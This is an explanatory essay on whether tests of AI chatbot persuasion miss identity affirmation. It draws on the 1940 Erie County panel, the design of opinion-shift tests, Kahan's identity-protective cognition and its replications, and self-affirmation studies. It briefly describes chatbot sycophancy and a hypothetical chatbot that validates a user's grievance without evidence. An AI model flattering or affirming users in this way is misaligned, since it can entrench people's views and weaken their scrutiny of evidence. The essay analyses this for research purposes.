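# Identity Affirmation and Belief Change in Tests of AI Persuasion

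## Belief change, affirmation and how persuasion is tested

Persuasion research studies how communication changes what people think and do. Its older subjects are propaganda, advertising and election campaigns. In recent years researchers have applied its methods to chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. These experiments usually test for belief change. Volunteers discuss a political question with a chatbot that argues for one side, and researchers check whether the volunteers' opinions have moved towards that side. But a conversation can also affirm the person who holds an opinion without changing the opinion, and a test of belief change may miss any influence this has.

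Suppose a government proposes a tariff on imported steel. A shopkeeper opposes it and rates her support at 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. After a chatbot takes her through figures on mill closures and national supply, some of which she finds convincing, she answers 55, which is mild support. A former steelworker has backed the tariff from the start and rates it 90. His chatbot tells him, without offering any figures, that his anger is justified, that politicians sold out people like him, and that those who call him backward never had to live with the consequences. He answers 90 again. An experimenter would record a shift of 20 points for the shopkeeper and none for the steelworker. Yet the conversation may have made him more certain of his view, more willing to join a demonstration, or less willing to listen to anyone on the other side. It may also have had no effect on him, since his friends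 tell him the same things every week.

### What can change in an attitude

Lumen Learning's *Persuasion* defines an attitude as a general predisposition towards something as good or bad. An attitude has a direction, for or against, and an extremity, which is its distance from neutral. With 50 as the midpoint, the steelworker's 90 is favourable and 40 points from neutral; a rating of 10 would be just as extreme in the opposite direction. Attitude strength is how firmly someone holds the attitude. It shows in how certain they are, how much the issue matters to them, whether they treat it as a question of right and wrong, and how well the attitude survives a counter-argument. Strength and extremity often go together, but someone may rate the tariff at 90 because of one article and drop to 60 after reading another, while a lifelong moderate may never move from 55.

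Identity affirmation is communication that confirms who a person is, which group they belong to or that their grievance is justified, with or without new arguments. Psychologists use a similar term, self-affirmation, for having people reflect on a value they hold dear, such as family or music, that is unrelated to the dispute, to make them less defensive. The steelworker's chatbot did nearly the reverse, since it addressed the identity at stake in the dispute. Flattery is praise for someone's qualities ("what a sharp question") and need not touch any group or grievance. Identity affirmation also differs from factual agreement. A chatbot that confirms the year the mill closed has endorsed a statement anyone can check, but if it adds that the closure was a betrayal of people like the steelworker, it has taken his side. Identity affirmation is not false or harmful by definition. The politicians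 may really have broken a promise, and a person with a real grievance may be right to want it acknowledged.

Whether strengthening a belief someone already holds counts as persuasion depends on the definition. Lumen Learning defines persuasion as an attempt to get people to behave in a way, or embrace a point of view, that they otherwise would not have. The steelworker already held his view, so by this definition the chatbot did not persuade him unless he went on to do something new. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of persuasion by computers, cites the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's wider definition of persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence another person's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to choose. A rise in certainty is a change of mental state, but the requirement of intention is harder to meet.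 A campaign that commissions a chatbot to stir up steelworkers intends to influence them. A commercial assistant that merely tends to agree with its users, which researchers call sycophancy, may have no such aim but could still affect them.

Affirmation is also hard to classify under the usual distinction between persuasion and manipulation. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Simon (2026) says that a persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator bypasses that process by deceiving them. The steelworker was given few such reasons, but may not have been lied to either.

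### Shaping, reinforcing and changing

In his 1980 essay *On Being Persuaded*, the American communication scholar Gerald Miller divided persuasion into three kinds, according to what happens to a person's responses. In response shaping, people acquire a response where they had none, as when voters form a first view of an unknown candidate. In response reinforcing, communication makes people firmer in a position they already lean toward and harder to move from it later. The steelworker is at most an example of this. In response changing, people give up one position for another, as the shopkeeper did. Most everyday talk of persuasion is about response changing, and so are most tests.

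Few scholars dispute that persuasion includes reinforcing attitudes as well as forming and changing them. In *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, Bennett and Iyengar accept that theories of persuasion generally cover all three, but they add that most social scientists consider reinforcement less consequential. This partly explains why so few experimenters try to measure it.

Psychologists who study conditioning use "reinforcement" in a narrower sense, for any event that makes the behaviour before it more likely. *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, an early experiment on agreement in conversation, relies on that sense. It tested whether agreeing with people or paraphrasing what they had said would make them state opinions more often, and it did. Because the experiment measured whether people voiced opinions, agreement could have an effect without anyone adopting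 a new one.

### Counting reinforcement in the 1940 election

The best-known attempt to count these kinds of influence separately is older than Miller's terms. In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed the presidential contest in Erie County, Ohio, between the Democratic incumbent, Franklin Roosevelt, and the Republican Wendell Willkie. They interviewed a panel of about 600 residents every month from May until just after the vote in November. Their book on the study, *The People's Choice*, has since appeared in a complete Greek edition, *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025).

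Interviewing the same people again revealed changes that the overall percentages did not show. In October, 42% of those who named a party intended to vote Democratic, and in November, 41% of those who voted did so. Yet 13% of the 483 people in that comparison had not done what they said they would do.

For the campaign as a whole, the authors set each person's voting intention in May and in October against an index of political predisposition. This was a rough forecast of how someone would vote, made from their economic status, their religion and whether they lived in town or country. Activation meant that an undecided person had arrived at the party that the index predicted. Conversion meant that a person had ended up with the other party, having been either undecided or in line with the index in May. Reinforcement covered everyone who named the same party both times. As percentages of the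 panel, the results were:

| Intention in May | October: as predicted | October: against the prediction | October: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 36 (reinforcement) | 2 (conversion) | 3 (partial conversion) |
| Against the prediction | 3 (double conversion) | 17 (reinforcement) | 3 (partial conversion) |
| Undecided | 14 (activation) | 6 (conversion) | 16 (no effect) |

The nine cells add up to 100%, of which reinforcement accounts for 53%, activation for 14% and conversion for 8%. Most of the converted had been undecided in May, although *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) describes the conversion figure as about 8% of voters making a switch. The figure is easy to misread because a separate tally of people who changed party during the campaign also came to 8%. In the table, only 5% named one party in May and the other in October, with 2%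 moving against the forecast and 3% moving into line with it. Lazarsfeld and colleagues thought their conversion figure was too high and their activation figure too low, because an index made of three social facts was a poor guide to many people's real leanings.

Their account of reinforcement is close to identity affirmation, though not the same. Party propaganda assured loyal voters that they were right, explained why and reminded them that others agreed. It also gave them "an arsenal of political arguments", so it combined affirmation with new reasons. One young Democratic woman had heard Roosevelt speak on the radio about his record. She remembered only that there had been fewer bank failures than under earlier presidents, but she told the interviewer that she had had no idea he had achieved so much. She did not change her vote, and she was relieved to have chosen well.

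The 53% figure is weak because the table cannot distinguish people who named the same party in May and October because the campaign put their doubts to rest from those who had no doubts and paid no attention. The researchers conceded that some constant voters surely needed no reinforcement, so 53% was a maximum. They also had no unexposed group for comparison, since everyone in Erie County had lived through the 1940 campaign. The study did have control panels, but as Lowery and De Fleur explain, these served to check whether repeated interviewing altered people's answers, which it hardly did. The researchers could not use them to measure the effects of the propaganda.

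Self-selection is a further problem. About two-thirds of the constant partisans had seen and heard more from their own side than from the other, and the keenest had the most one-sided exposure. The speeches may have made them firm, or people who were already firm may have chosen to hear them. Bennett and Iyengar raise this objection against anyone who hopes to find media effects in reinforcement after failing to find them in attitude change. They argue that researchers can claim an effect, whether reinforcement or conversion, only if people did not choose their own exposure.

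The sociologist Todd Gitlin attacked the same tradition from the opposite side in *Media Sociology* (1978). He examined a later study by Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz in which interviewers asked people whether they had recently changed their minds and, if so, who had influenced them. If people had not changed their minds, the researchers assumed that nobody had influenced them. Gitlin pointed out that someone might begin to change their mind and then hear something that brought them back. This happened to an unemployed labourer in the Erie County interviews. He supported Roosevelt at the start of the campaign, switched to the Republicans in August because he disliked the idea of a third term, and returned after a radio commentator said that Hitler and Mussolini wanted Willkie to win. A comparison of only his first and last positions would show no change. Lowery and De Fleur put waverers who returned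 to their first choice at 15%. These waverers are better evidence for reinforcement than the 53%, because the monthly interviews recorded both their doubts and their return, although the evidence rests partly on people's own explanations of why they returned.

Gitlin also complained that researchers treated reinforcement as a minor matter when it is "an indispensable link between attitudes and actions". Mobilisation means getting people to act on a view, including one they already hold. In the Erie County panel, for example, six of the 65 people who said in October that they would not vote did vote, all for the Republican candidate. All six said that a Republican party worker had called on them at the last moment and talked them into going. Six people prove little about campaigns in general, but a researcher who had asked them only which candidate they preferred could have found no change.

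### The opinion-shift test

Experimenters who study chatbots address self-selection by deciding who hears what. Their standard design is an opinion-shift test.

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "The government should put a tariff on imported steel", usually from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each of them at random to a treatment group or a control group.
3. The treatment group talks with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for one side. The control group talks about something unrelated or has no conversation.
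4. Everyone rates the statement again.
5. The researchers compare the two groups' average final ratings.

The estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta} = s\,(\bar{Y}_T - \bar{Y}_C)$$

where $\bar{Y}_T$ is the mean final rating in the treatment group and $\bar{Y}_C$ the mean final rating in the control group. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the chatbot argued for the statement and $-1$ if it argued against it, so that movement towards the chatbot's target always comes out positive. If a chatbot argues for the tariff and the groups finish at 58 and 50, the estimate is 8 points. If it argues against the tariff and they finish at 43 and 50, the estimate is 7.

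A person's two ratings can differ for reasons other than the message, so comparing them is not enough to measure persuasion. People may see the news in between, or reconsider simply because someone has asked them twice. The control group's ratings drift too, and subtracting its average removes the drift. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their interest in the message, which nobody could arrange in Erie County. The first rating still lets researchers make the estimate more precise by allowing for where each person began. It also lets them distinguish participants who crossed the midpoint from those who moved further in the direction they already leaned.

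The method has produced solid findings about belief change. Simon describes what is probably the largest public experiment of this type. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people discuss several hundred political issues with 19 language models. Attitudes moved by about 10 points on average relative to the control group.

The steelworker, though, counts as a 90 in this formula whether or not he talked with the chatbot. This is partly because opposite shifts can cancel in an average and a person near 100 has almost no room to move higher, but mainly because the formula's only outcome is the final opinion. Random assignment doesn't require that choice. A researcher could randomly assign people to hear that their anger is justified, then ask how certain they are or offer them a petition to sign. This would fully meet Bennett and Iyengar's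 objection.

### What an unchanged rating can mean

The steelworker's second rating of 90 has two possible explanations. Affirmation may change people's certainty, hostility or readiness to act without changing their ratings, in which case opinion-shift tests miss a real effect. Or telling people what they already believe may have almost no effect.

There are several reasons to think there is little to miss. Coppock (2016) analysed 20 persuasion experiments and found no group, whether defined by demographics, prior attitude or both, that moved away from the information they received. This counts against the idea that ordinary political messages drive opponents apart unnoticed. Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade people but doubts that this will matter as much as some claim, partly because it is hard to get people's attention in the first place. His argument is weaker for affirmation,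 because people seek it out; Bennett and Iyengar write of audiences who "dial up their own reinforcement". But people who seek affirmation have usually had plenty already, and another source may add very little.

Coppock's results also leave room for an effect that the rating does not register. People in his experiments seemed to update as Bayes' rule prescribes, ending up at a weighted average of their prior belief and the new information. In the simplest version of that rule, a belief has a mean $m_0$ and a precision $p_0$, which is higher the more certain the person is. A message that points to the value $x$ with precision $p$ produces

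$$m_1 = \frac{p_0 m_0 + p\,x}{p_0 + p}, \qquad p_1 = p_0 + p .$$

When the message matches what the person already thinks, $x$ equals $m_0$, so the mean doesn't change but the precision still rises. Suppose the steelworker starts with a mean of 90 and a precision of 4, and the chatbot's approval is a message with precision 1. His mean remains 90 and his precision rises to 5. Later he meets a counter-argument that points to 40, also with precision 1. His mean falls to about 82, whereas it would have fallen to 80 without the chatbot's approval.

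Even for an ideal reasoner, affirmation can build resistance that doesn't show up in a rating taken straight after the conversation, though in this example the resistance is only about two points. It could be much larger for someone who weighs evidence in a way that protects their standing in a group they value, as the theory of identity-protective cognition proposes. If the steelworker thinks the chatbot is just flattering him and gives its approval no weight, the counter-argument lowers his rating to 80, as it would have before the affirmation.

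## Kahan's experiments on reasoning that protects group identity

How much a counter-argument changes the steelworker's opinion depends on how much weight he gives it. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, argues in his theory of identity-protective cognition that on certain subjects people set that weight to suit their group. If he is right, confirming someone's membership of a group might change how they treat later arguments, even if it doesn't change their opinion.

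### Facts as badges of membership

An American's view on whether humans are heating the planet is a good guide to their view on whether concealed handguns affect crime, even though the two questions rest on separate evidence. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) argues that this happens because some positions on matters of fact have become signs of group membership. People recognise a position as their side's and, usually without noticing, credit or dismiss evidence to stay in line with it.

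Kahan thinks this kind of reasoning can make sense for the individual. One steelworker's view of climate change will not affect the climate, and his vote will almost certainly not change policy. But if he drops a view that his workmates treat as a sign of loyalty, he may lose their trust and perhaps some work. The harm is to society as a whole, because a country in which everyone reasons this way will be slow to agree on what the evidence shows. Kahan also thinks that few facts become signs of loyalty. Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, and he expects people to follow the evidence on questions like that. Views that signal loyalty can also endanger the people who hold them. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) points out that doubt about COVID vaccines became a sign of loyalty in some conservative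 American groups, and that this doubt could lead to people's deaths.

Kahan states the thesis in terms of Bayes' rule. For a claim $H$ that is either true or false, and a piece of evidence $E$, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the weight of the evidence: how much more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the steelworker puts the odds that the tariff will save more jobs than it destroys at 4 to 1, which is 80%. He then reads a report that finds the opposite. If such a report is four times as likely to appear when the claim is false, its likelihood ratio is 1/4, and his odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If he decides that people who despise towns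 like his must have written it, he may give it a ratio of 1, and his odds remain 4 to 1.

Reasoning that protects group identity is compatible with Bayes' rule, which does not specify how people arrive at the likelihood ratio. Someone who wants the truth will base it on a report's methods and its authors' record, while someone with confirmation bias will base it on whether the report fits what they already believe. Kahan argues that people base it on group loyalty. This is easy to mistake for confirmation bias, because group loyalty has usually shaped their earlier beliefs as well.

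Experimenters can separate identity-protective reasoning from confirmation bias by changing what a piece of evidence means for people's group without changing their earlier beliefs. Kahan and several colleagues did this in 2015 with evidence of global warming, and found two effects that confirmation bias would not predict. People with strong pro-market values, who tend to doubt climate change, found the evidence more convincing if they had first read about geoengineering, a technical remedy that would not require limits on industry. People with anti-market values found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about the need for stricter emission limits.

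### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues compare this thesis with a more familiar one, that public disputes about science arise because people understand evidence poorly. If poor understanding is the cause, opposing partisans who are good with numbers should disagree less than those who are not. If people reason to protect their group, partisans who are good with numbers should disagree more, because they are better able to do so.

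In April and May 2013 the polling firm YouGov ran the experiment online with 1,111 American adults. They answered nine word problems that measure numeracy, meaning skill with numbers together with a habit of checking first impressions. The average score was 3.7. The researchers combined party and ideology into a single scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. Each participant then saw one of four versions of a table of invented results and chose the conclusion that it supported. One version reported a trial of a new cream for skin rashes:

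| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of the 128 who did not use it, so patients were less likely to recover if they used the cream. Two other facts misleadingly suggest that it works. Most patients who used the cream got better, but this leaves out the patients who did not use it. More patients got better with the cream than without it, but more than twice as many patients used it as did not. To see that the cream does not work, people have to compare fractions, which *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* explains is harder than comparing whole numbers. A second version had the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the cream effective.

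The other two versions replaced the patients with cities. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public from cities that had not, and the columns separated cities where crime fell from cities where it rose. The headings differed between the two versions, so that cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise in one and fall in the other.

Of the participants, 59% chose the wrong answer. Numeracy had a large effect on answers to the skin-cream problem, while politics had no meaningful effect. Among participants who had solved at least seven of the nine numeracy problems, 75% of those given the skin-cream table read it correctly, but only 57% of those given the gun-ban table did. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much more likely partisans were to solve the gun-ban problem when the right answer suited their politics than when it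 did not.

| Numeracy score | Advantage when the right answer suited a person's politics |
|---|---|
| 3 out of 9 | 25 percentage points (±10) |
| 7 out of 9 | 45 percentage points (±14) |

The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer fit their politics. When the table showed crime rising after a ban, numerate conservative Republicans were 21 points more likely to read it correctly than less numerate ones. When it showed crime falling, numerate liberal Democrats were 32 points more likely to do so than their less numerate counterparts. When the correct answer went against their politics, the corresponding advantages were 3 and 11 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

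This became one of the most famous results in political psychology, although the central estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could have been as small as 4. The researchers also asked participants only what a table showed, not whether it had changed their minds about gun bans. A Democrat could have read the table correctly, decided that one odd set of figures proved little, and kept the same view.

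### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

Other researchers have replicated the effect of politics more successfully than the effect of numeracy. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people read data in ways that favoured their politics, but numerate people did so no more than others. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans gave correct answers at nearly the same rates whichever way the data pointed, so the study does not support even the general effect of politics on those topics.

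In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report that one independent team, in Australia, replicated the numeracy result, while six failed to and three had mixed results. Kahan and Ellen Peters, another author of the original study, had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original authors had agreed that the panel was suitable. They used the numbers from the original study and added four topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

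Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. More numerate participants did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, a politically welcome answer even helped less numerate participants more. Those with below-median numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while the advantage for those above the median was about 2 points and not statistically significant.

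The popular version of Kahan's finding, that smarter people are more biased about politics, has poor support. The 9.3 points are better evidence for his underlying thesis because they come from a larger and more representative sample. They also show that people on both sides often read unwelcome figures correctly.

### Trust and earlier beliefs

Even a reliable effect of politics may have a cause other than loyalty. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence on climate change fits a model in which everyone wants the truth but people trust different sources. A reader who distrusts a source will give its message a low precision, $p$ in the earlier formula for an average rating, however sincerely they want to be right. One sceptic might reject a scientific report because it threatens his beliefs,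 while another rejects it because he has never trusted scientists. Both end up with the same opinion, so a researcher who sees only that opinion cannot tell why each of them rejected the report.

In one experiment Druckman and McGrath discuss, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change moved Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been defending a belief, or they may have known enough about climate scientists' reputation in their party to give the message little credit. A more trusted messenger should help persuade readers who distrust the source, but readers who are defending a belief need some reason to want a different conclusion, or less reason to fear it. Druckman and McGrath say only that researchers have seldom shown motivated reasoning, not that it is rare.

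Their objection applies most strongly to studies in which people judge a source. In 2011 Kahan and two colleagues showed people the credentials of eminent scientists and asked whether each was an expert on a topic such as global warming. People mostly said yes if the scientist took their own group's position. Kahan interprets this as group loyalty determining the likelihood ratio. But someone who honestly thinks that most experts reject a claim has some reason to doubt the expertise of a scientist who accepts it.

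The gun-ban table is less open to this objection, because participants only had to say what the figures showed, whoever had collected them. Participants' earlier beliefs are a bigger problem. A result that threatens people's politics usually also contradicts what they believed before, and people reason differently about surprising evidence even on non-political subjects. Kahan and colleagues found a hint of this in their own data. A participant of average politics was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun-ban table correctly when it showed crime rising rather than falling. They had not predicted this and suggested that many people of all outlooks expected a ban to fail.

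Stagnaro and colleagues tested whether earlier beliefs explain the advantage of a politically welcome answer by asking about those beliefs and controlling for them. The advantage fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and earlier beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. Loyalty therefore seems to have an effect that prior belief alone does not explain, though a few survey answers only roughly measure a person's beliefs about gun control, and better measures might shrink the 8 points further.

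### A benchmark for unbiased updating

Kahan's experiments measured how people judge evidence. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) examined what people believed after seeing evidence, and whether those beliefs were wrong by any definite standard. They gave 501 Americans 16 political claims from fact-checking websites, such as that wages rose in Barack Obama's last four years in office. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, the chance that each claim was true. They then saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times out of three, and later rated the claim again.

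These steps supply every term in Bayes' rule. If a participant starts at 60% and sees TRUE, the unbiased answer is

$$\frac{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

so a second rating of 80% overshoots by 5 points. A political bias would appear as overshooting on news that favours one's party and undershooting on news that harms it.

The researchers also gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting but wrong answer. People with higher scores ended up closer to the unbiased benchmark, though the correlation with their average error was modest, at −0.20, and weaker still on an alternative measure of error. Low scorers moved too little on news that favoured their party and too far on news that harmed it. High scorers were nearer the benchmark in both cases, so their stronger response to welcome news does not show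 that they were more biased.

People may not all accept a stated accuracy of two in three, so in a second experiment with 1,004 people, Tappin and colleagues asked participants how reliable they thought the signals were and calculated each person's benchmark from their answer. People generally changed their beliefs less than their own estimates required, but analytic thinkers again came closer to the benchmark.

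However, the test put little pressure on participants' group identities. Few people's identity depends on their view of wage growth in Obama's second term, and the evidence was a single word with no argument and no author. Tappin and colleagues accept that entrenched issues such as gun control might produce more bias. Their participants also came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and Kahan considers its conservative workers too atypical for this kind of research. The experiments show that analytic thinking does not make people more partisan in general, but they provide little evidence about people whose neighbours would see a change of mind as a betrayal.

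### Motivation to calculate

The philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a different doubt. They grant the numeracy result for the sake of argument and ask what would produce it. On Kahan's account, a numerate Democrat glances at the table and gets the impression that gun bans increase crime. She dislikes this, so she does the arithmetic and finds that the table supports a ban. Another numerate Democrat sees the version with the headings swapped. His first impression is that bans reduce crime, which pleases him, so he skips the arithmetic and gets the answer wrong.

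Neither of them has adjusted the weight of any evidence to protect an identity, since the first did the arithmetic correctly and the second didn't do it at all. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that this account involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning in Kahan's sense, so the numeracy result would not support his thesis even if it were reliable. They also notice that a pleasing first impression cannot fully explain why numerate people skip the arithmetic for the gun ban, because they do it for the skin cream, where they have nothing at stake. Perhaps numerate people fear what they would find, which would be a motive for avoiding evidence, as when people choose not to read a newspaper that opposes their views.

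They dispute Kahan's explanation of the numeracy result and what the result can support, but not his data. The second Democrat still reaches a false conclusion because it suits him. His case may be more important for identity affirmation, because he has stopped checking without having to resist anything. A chatbot that agrees with the steelworker could also lead him to stop checking, without changing his opinion.

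### When resistance protects the truth

Kahan accepts that identity-protective reasoning can be rational for individuals in the sense that it serves their social interests. Some philosophers go further and argue that it can help people reach the truth, because the available evidence is sometimes misleading. In the nineteenth century, medical experts agreed that strenuous exercise such as long-distance running was dangerous for women. Because race organisers excluded women, hardly anyone could produce evidence to the contrary. A woman who simply followed the available evidence would have accepted a false claim about herself. She had a better chance of recognising the error if she cared about her standing as a woman and therefore examined the experts' claims harder than a neutral reader would.

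On this view, groups with little power often face evidence that others have collected, selected and interpreted to their disadvantage, and a bias in their own favour can partly correct for it. A second argument is that some stubbornness can stop a whole community from abandoning a good theory too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this effect in simulated groups of scientists in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). Barry Marshall and Robin Warren met ridicule when they correctly proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

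The defence holds only if people still give way when the evidence against them is strong enough, if the flaws they find in it are real, and if rival groups keep sharing what they know. Partisans who distrust everything the other side says do not meet the last condition. The defence also gives people no way to tell whether the evidence they distrust really is skewed, and a conspiracy theorist is sure that it is. Still, an outsider cannot assume that the steelworker is reasoning badly when he dismisses a report on tariffs. His suspicion is useful if the report includes cheaper cars but leaves out what happened to towns like his.

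### Affirming the self before the argument

Self-affirmation rests on the idea that if people resist evidence because it threatens who they are, they should resist less when they feel secure. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* by giving supporters and opponents of the death penalty evidence against their own position. Participants who had first affirmed another source of self-worth, for instance by writing about a value that mattered to them, found the evidence more persuasive than those who had not.

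In a further experiment, participants heard from an advocate who shared their view on abortion. After self-affirmation, they were more critical of the advocate and less confident in their own attitude. A researcher who recorded only which side people took would probably have missed this change in attitude strength.

Cohen, Sherman and colleagues (2007), in *Bridging the Partisan Divide*, found that the effect of self-affirmation depended on what people were thinking about. In one study, participants assessed a report critical of American foreign policy. Self-affirmation made their assessments depend less on their politics when the researchers had drawn attention to how the issue related to their identity, but not when the researchers had stressed being rational. In negotiations over abortion policy, affirmed participants conceded more if they had been thinking about their convictions, but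 less if the emphasis was on reaching a compromise.

These results suggest that affirmation and belief change can work together. A chatbot might first ask the steelworker about his family and what he is proud of, then show him figures on the jobs that tariffs destroy. He might move further down from 90 than if he had seen only the figures. An opinion-shift test would measure the change, but researchers couldn't tell whether the affirmation contributed unless they also tested the figures alone. The theory gives no reason to expect the same effect from his original chatbot, which affirmed the identity at stake and may have given him more to protect.

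Later evidence for self-affirmation is less encouraging. Binning, Sherman and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing the Other Side*, reported that it made Democrats and Republicans less partisan in judging the candidates just before the 2008 presidential election. But Nyhan and Reifler (2019), in *The Roles of Information Deficits and Identity Threat in the Prevalence of Misperceptions*, found that it did not consistently make people more willing to accept uncomfortable facts, and that presenting the facts in a graph worked better. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, brought together studies by several separate teams that used different exercises and measured policy attitudes, factual beliefs, belief in conspiracies and hostility to the other party. The teams consistently found little effect.

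A writing exercise may be too weak to offset a lifetime of party loyalty. A long conversation with a chatbot might do more, but nobody can infer that from these studies. Self-affirmation could plausibly make people more open to political argument, but so far it has not done so reliably.

### What a stated opinion expresses

Some people may give their side's answer on a survey to show their group identity, without quite believing it. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Americans factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. They offered some participants a small payment for each correct answer. Payment reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half, and the gap shrank further when the researchers also paid people for admitting that they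 did not know. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Prior, Sood and Khanna found that both payment and a simple request to be accurate reduced partisan differences in reports of economic conditions.

Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, devised a test that needed no payment. Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, they showed people unlabelled photographs of the crowds at his ceremony and at Obama's in 2009, and asked which contained more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but about 15% of Trump voters chose the other picture, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. The Trump voters who did so probably recognised the pictures and used the question to support their side, since it is hard to believe that so many misjudged the photographs.

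Most Trump voters did choose the fuller picture, however, and other researchers have found less pretence. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, ran several experiments to test whether Americans who endorse political rumours really believe them, and concluded that most do. Paying people for correct answers also doesn't always reveal what they believe, because those who want the money may give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, even if they don't believe it.

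In a test of persuasion, a rating can therefore move without any change in belief. The shopkeeper may go from 35 to 55 because she feels less need to show which side she is on, or because she thinks the researchers would like her to. Conversely, a partisan may take in the evidence and still give the party's answer. Tappin and colleagues recount a similar finding outside politics, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in 1987. Women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other readers of research linking heavy coffee-drinking in women to a disease, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. Their criticism alone would have suggested that the research had not influenced them.

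Sincere answers can also mislead. In *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, Kahan criticises researchers who treat an unchanged mind as proof of motivated reasoning. Someone may give new evidence its full weight and still keep their position because they were already nearly certain or had taken the same evidence into account before. In his 2016 essay, he illustrates this with six imaginary people who read a study showing that humans cause global warming and all agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 3.

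| | Party | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donny | Democrat | 67% | 86% | The study was new to him |
| Dave | Democrat | 91% | 97% | The study was new to him |
| Daphne | Democrat | 33% | 60% | The study was new to her |
| Rita | Republican | 1% | 3% | New to her, but she began almost certain |
| Ron | Republican | 9% | 9% | He already knew the study |
| Rose | Republican | 67% | 67% | She already knew the study |

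The gap between the parties' average beliefs grows from 38 points to about 55. Nobody has distorted the evidence to suit themselves, although the wider gap makes it look as if partisans have. Daphne is the only one who crosses the midpoint. Rita has tripled her odds, a proportional change as large as Daphne's, but she has moved only two points on a 100-point scale.

Kahan's remedy is to give people the same evidence, vary what it implies for their group, and compare how much weight they give it. By that standard, people can show motivated reasoning without changing their opinion. Kahan also predicts that opposing groups who reason this way will not converge, however much sound evidence they receive. That prediction looks too strong as a general rule. Coppock found no group whose opinions shifted against the information it received, and facts supplied by chatbots have since changed people's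 opinions even on polarised topics.

Paying for accuracy works only for questions that have a correct answer. Opinion-shift tests usually measure views on policy, and researchers can't pay the steelworker for a correct answer about whether the government should impose a tariff. They could pay him for accurately predicting how many jobs it will save. If he rates the tariff at 90 but predicts that it will save few jobs when money depends on his accuracy, his rating may reflect loyalty, or reasons other than jobs, more than a belief that the tariff will work.

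## Russia's Internet Research Agency and the search for changed opinions

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media from about 2013 to 2018. Its staff wrote mainly about race, religion, immigration, guns and regional pride, for people who already cared about these subjects. They seldom named a candidate. The campaign is a real-world test of whether measures of opinion miss the effects of affirmation. Two research teams later looked for changes in Americans who had encountered the campaign, and neither found any.

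### How the agency built its audiences

*Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, published by the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2019, is the fullest official account of the agency. The agency worked from St Petersburg with money from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to Vladimir Putin. In 2015 it had about 400 employees, who worked 12-hour shifts. One former employee said that managers forbade staff working on the United States from promoting Russia. The staff's task was "to set Americans against their own government".

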